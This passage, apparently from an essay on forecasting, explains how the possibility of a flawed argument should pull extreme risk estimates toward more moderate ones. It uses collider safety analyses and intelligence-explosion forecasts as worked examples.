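Serious flaws are common even in careful work. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a real flaw in the case for its safety. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean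 that the danger is greater.

An argument about superintelligence must be much more likely to contain a serious flaw than a calculation in particle physics, so extremely low estimates are hard to sustain. Someone who accepts Thorstad's reasons for putting the risk at 0.00002%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that they are mistaken and that the risk would then be 3%, should put the risk at 0.15%, which is still low but 7,500 times as high.

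The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that makes an intelligence explosion 95% likely once AI matches human researchers. If the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and an explosion would be only 20% likely in that case, the overall probability is 95% × 0.7 + 20% × 0.3 = 72.5%, which is still likely but no longer close to certain. A persuasive argument that nobody has been able to test is still fairly likely to be wrong, so there is good reason to distrust anyone who goes straight from such an argument to near-certainty.

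Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed moves the estimate towards the probability one would give without the argument. That probability is usually the hardest number to choose. If the case for an intelligence explosion were flawed, the chance of one would depend on the remaining evidence, and needn't be zero or 50%. Someone who gave 70% instead of 95% because they already doubted the argument has made this correction and shouldn't make it again.

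Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments that support the same answer. In the example of the 0.1% risk, suppose a second argument also gives 0.1% and also has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is only 1%, and the total risk falls from 0.59% to about 0.15%. A safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider got much of its strength from combining three arguments, so that if one failed, the others could still support the conclusion.

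Independent estimates are much harder to find in work on intelligence explosions. Several economic models may give similar answers because they all assume that enough weak researchers can equal a brilliant one, or because they all leave out the computing power that experiments need. If that shared assumption is wrong, they are all wrong, so their agreement adds little evidence.
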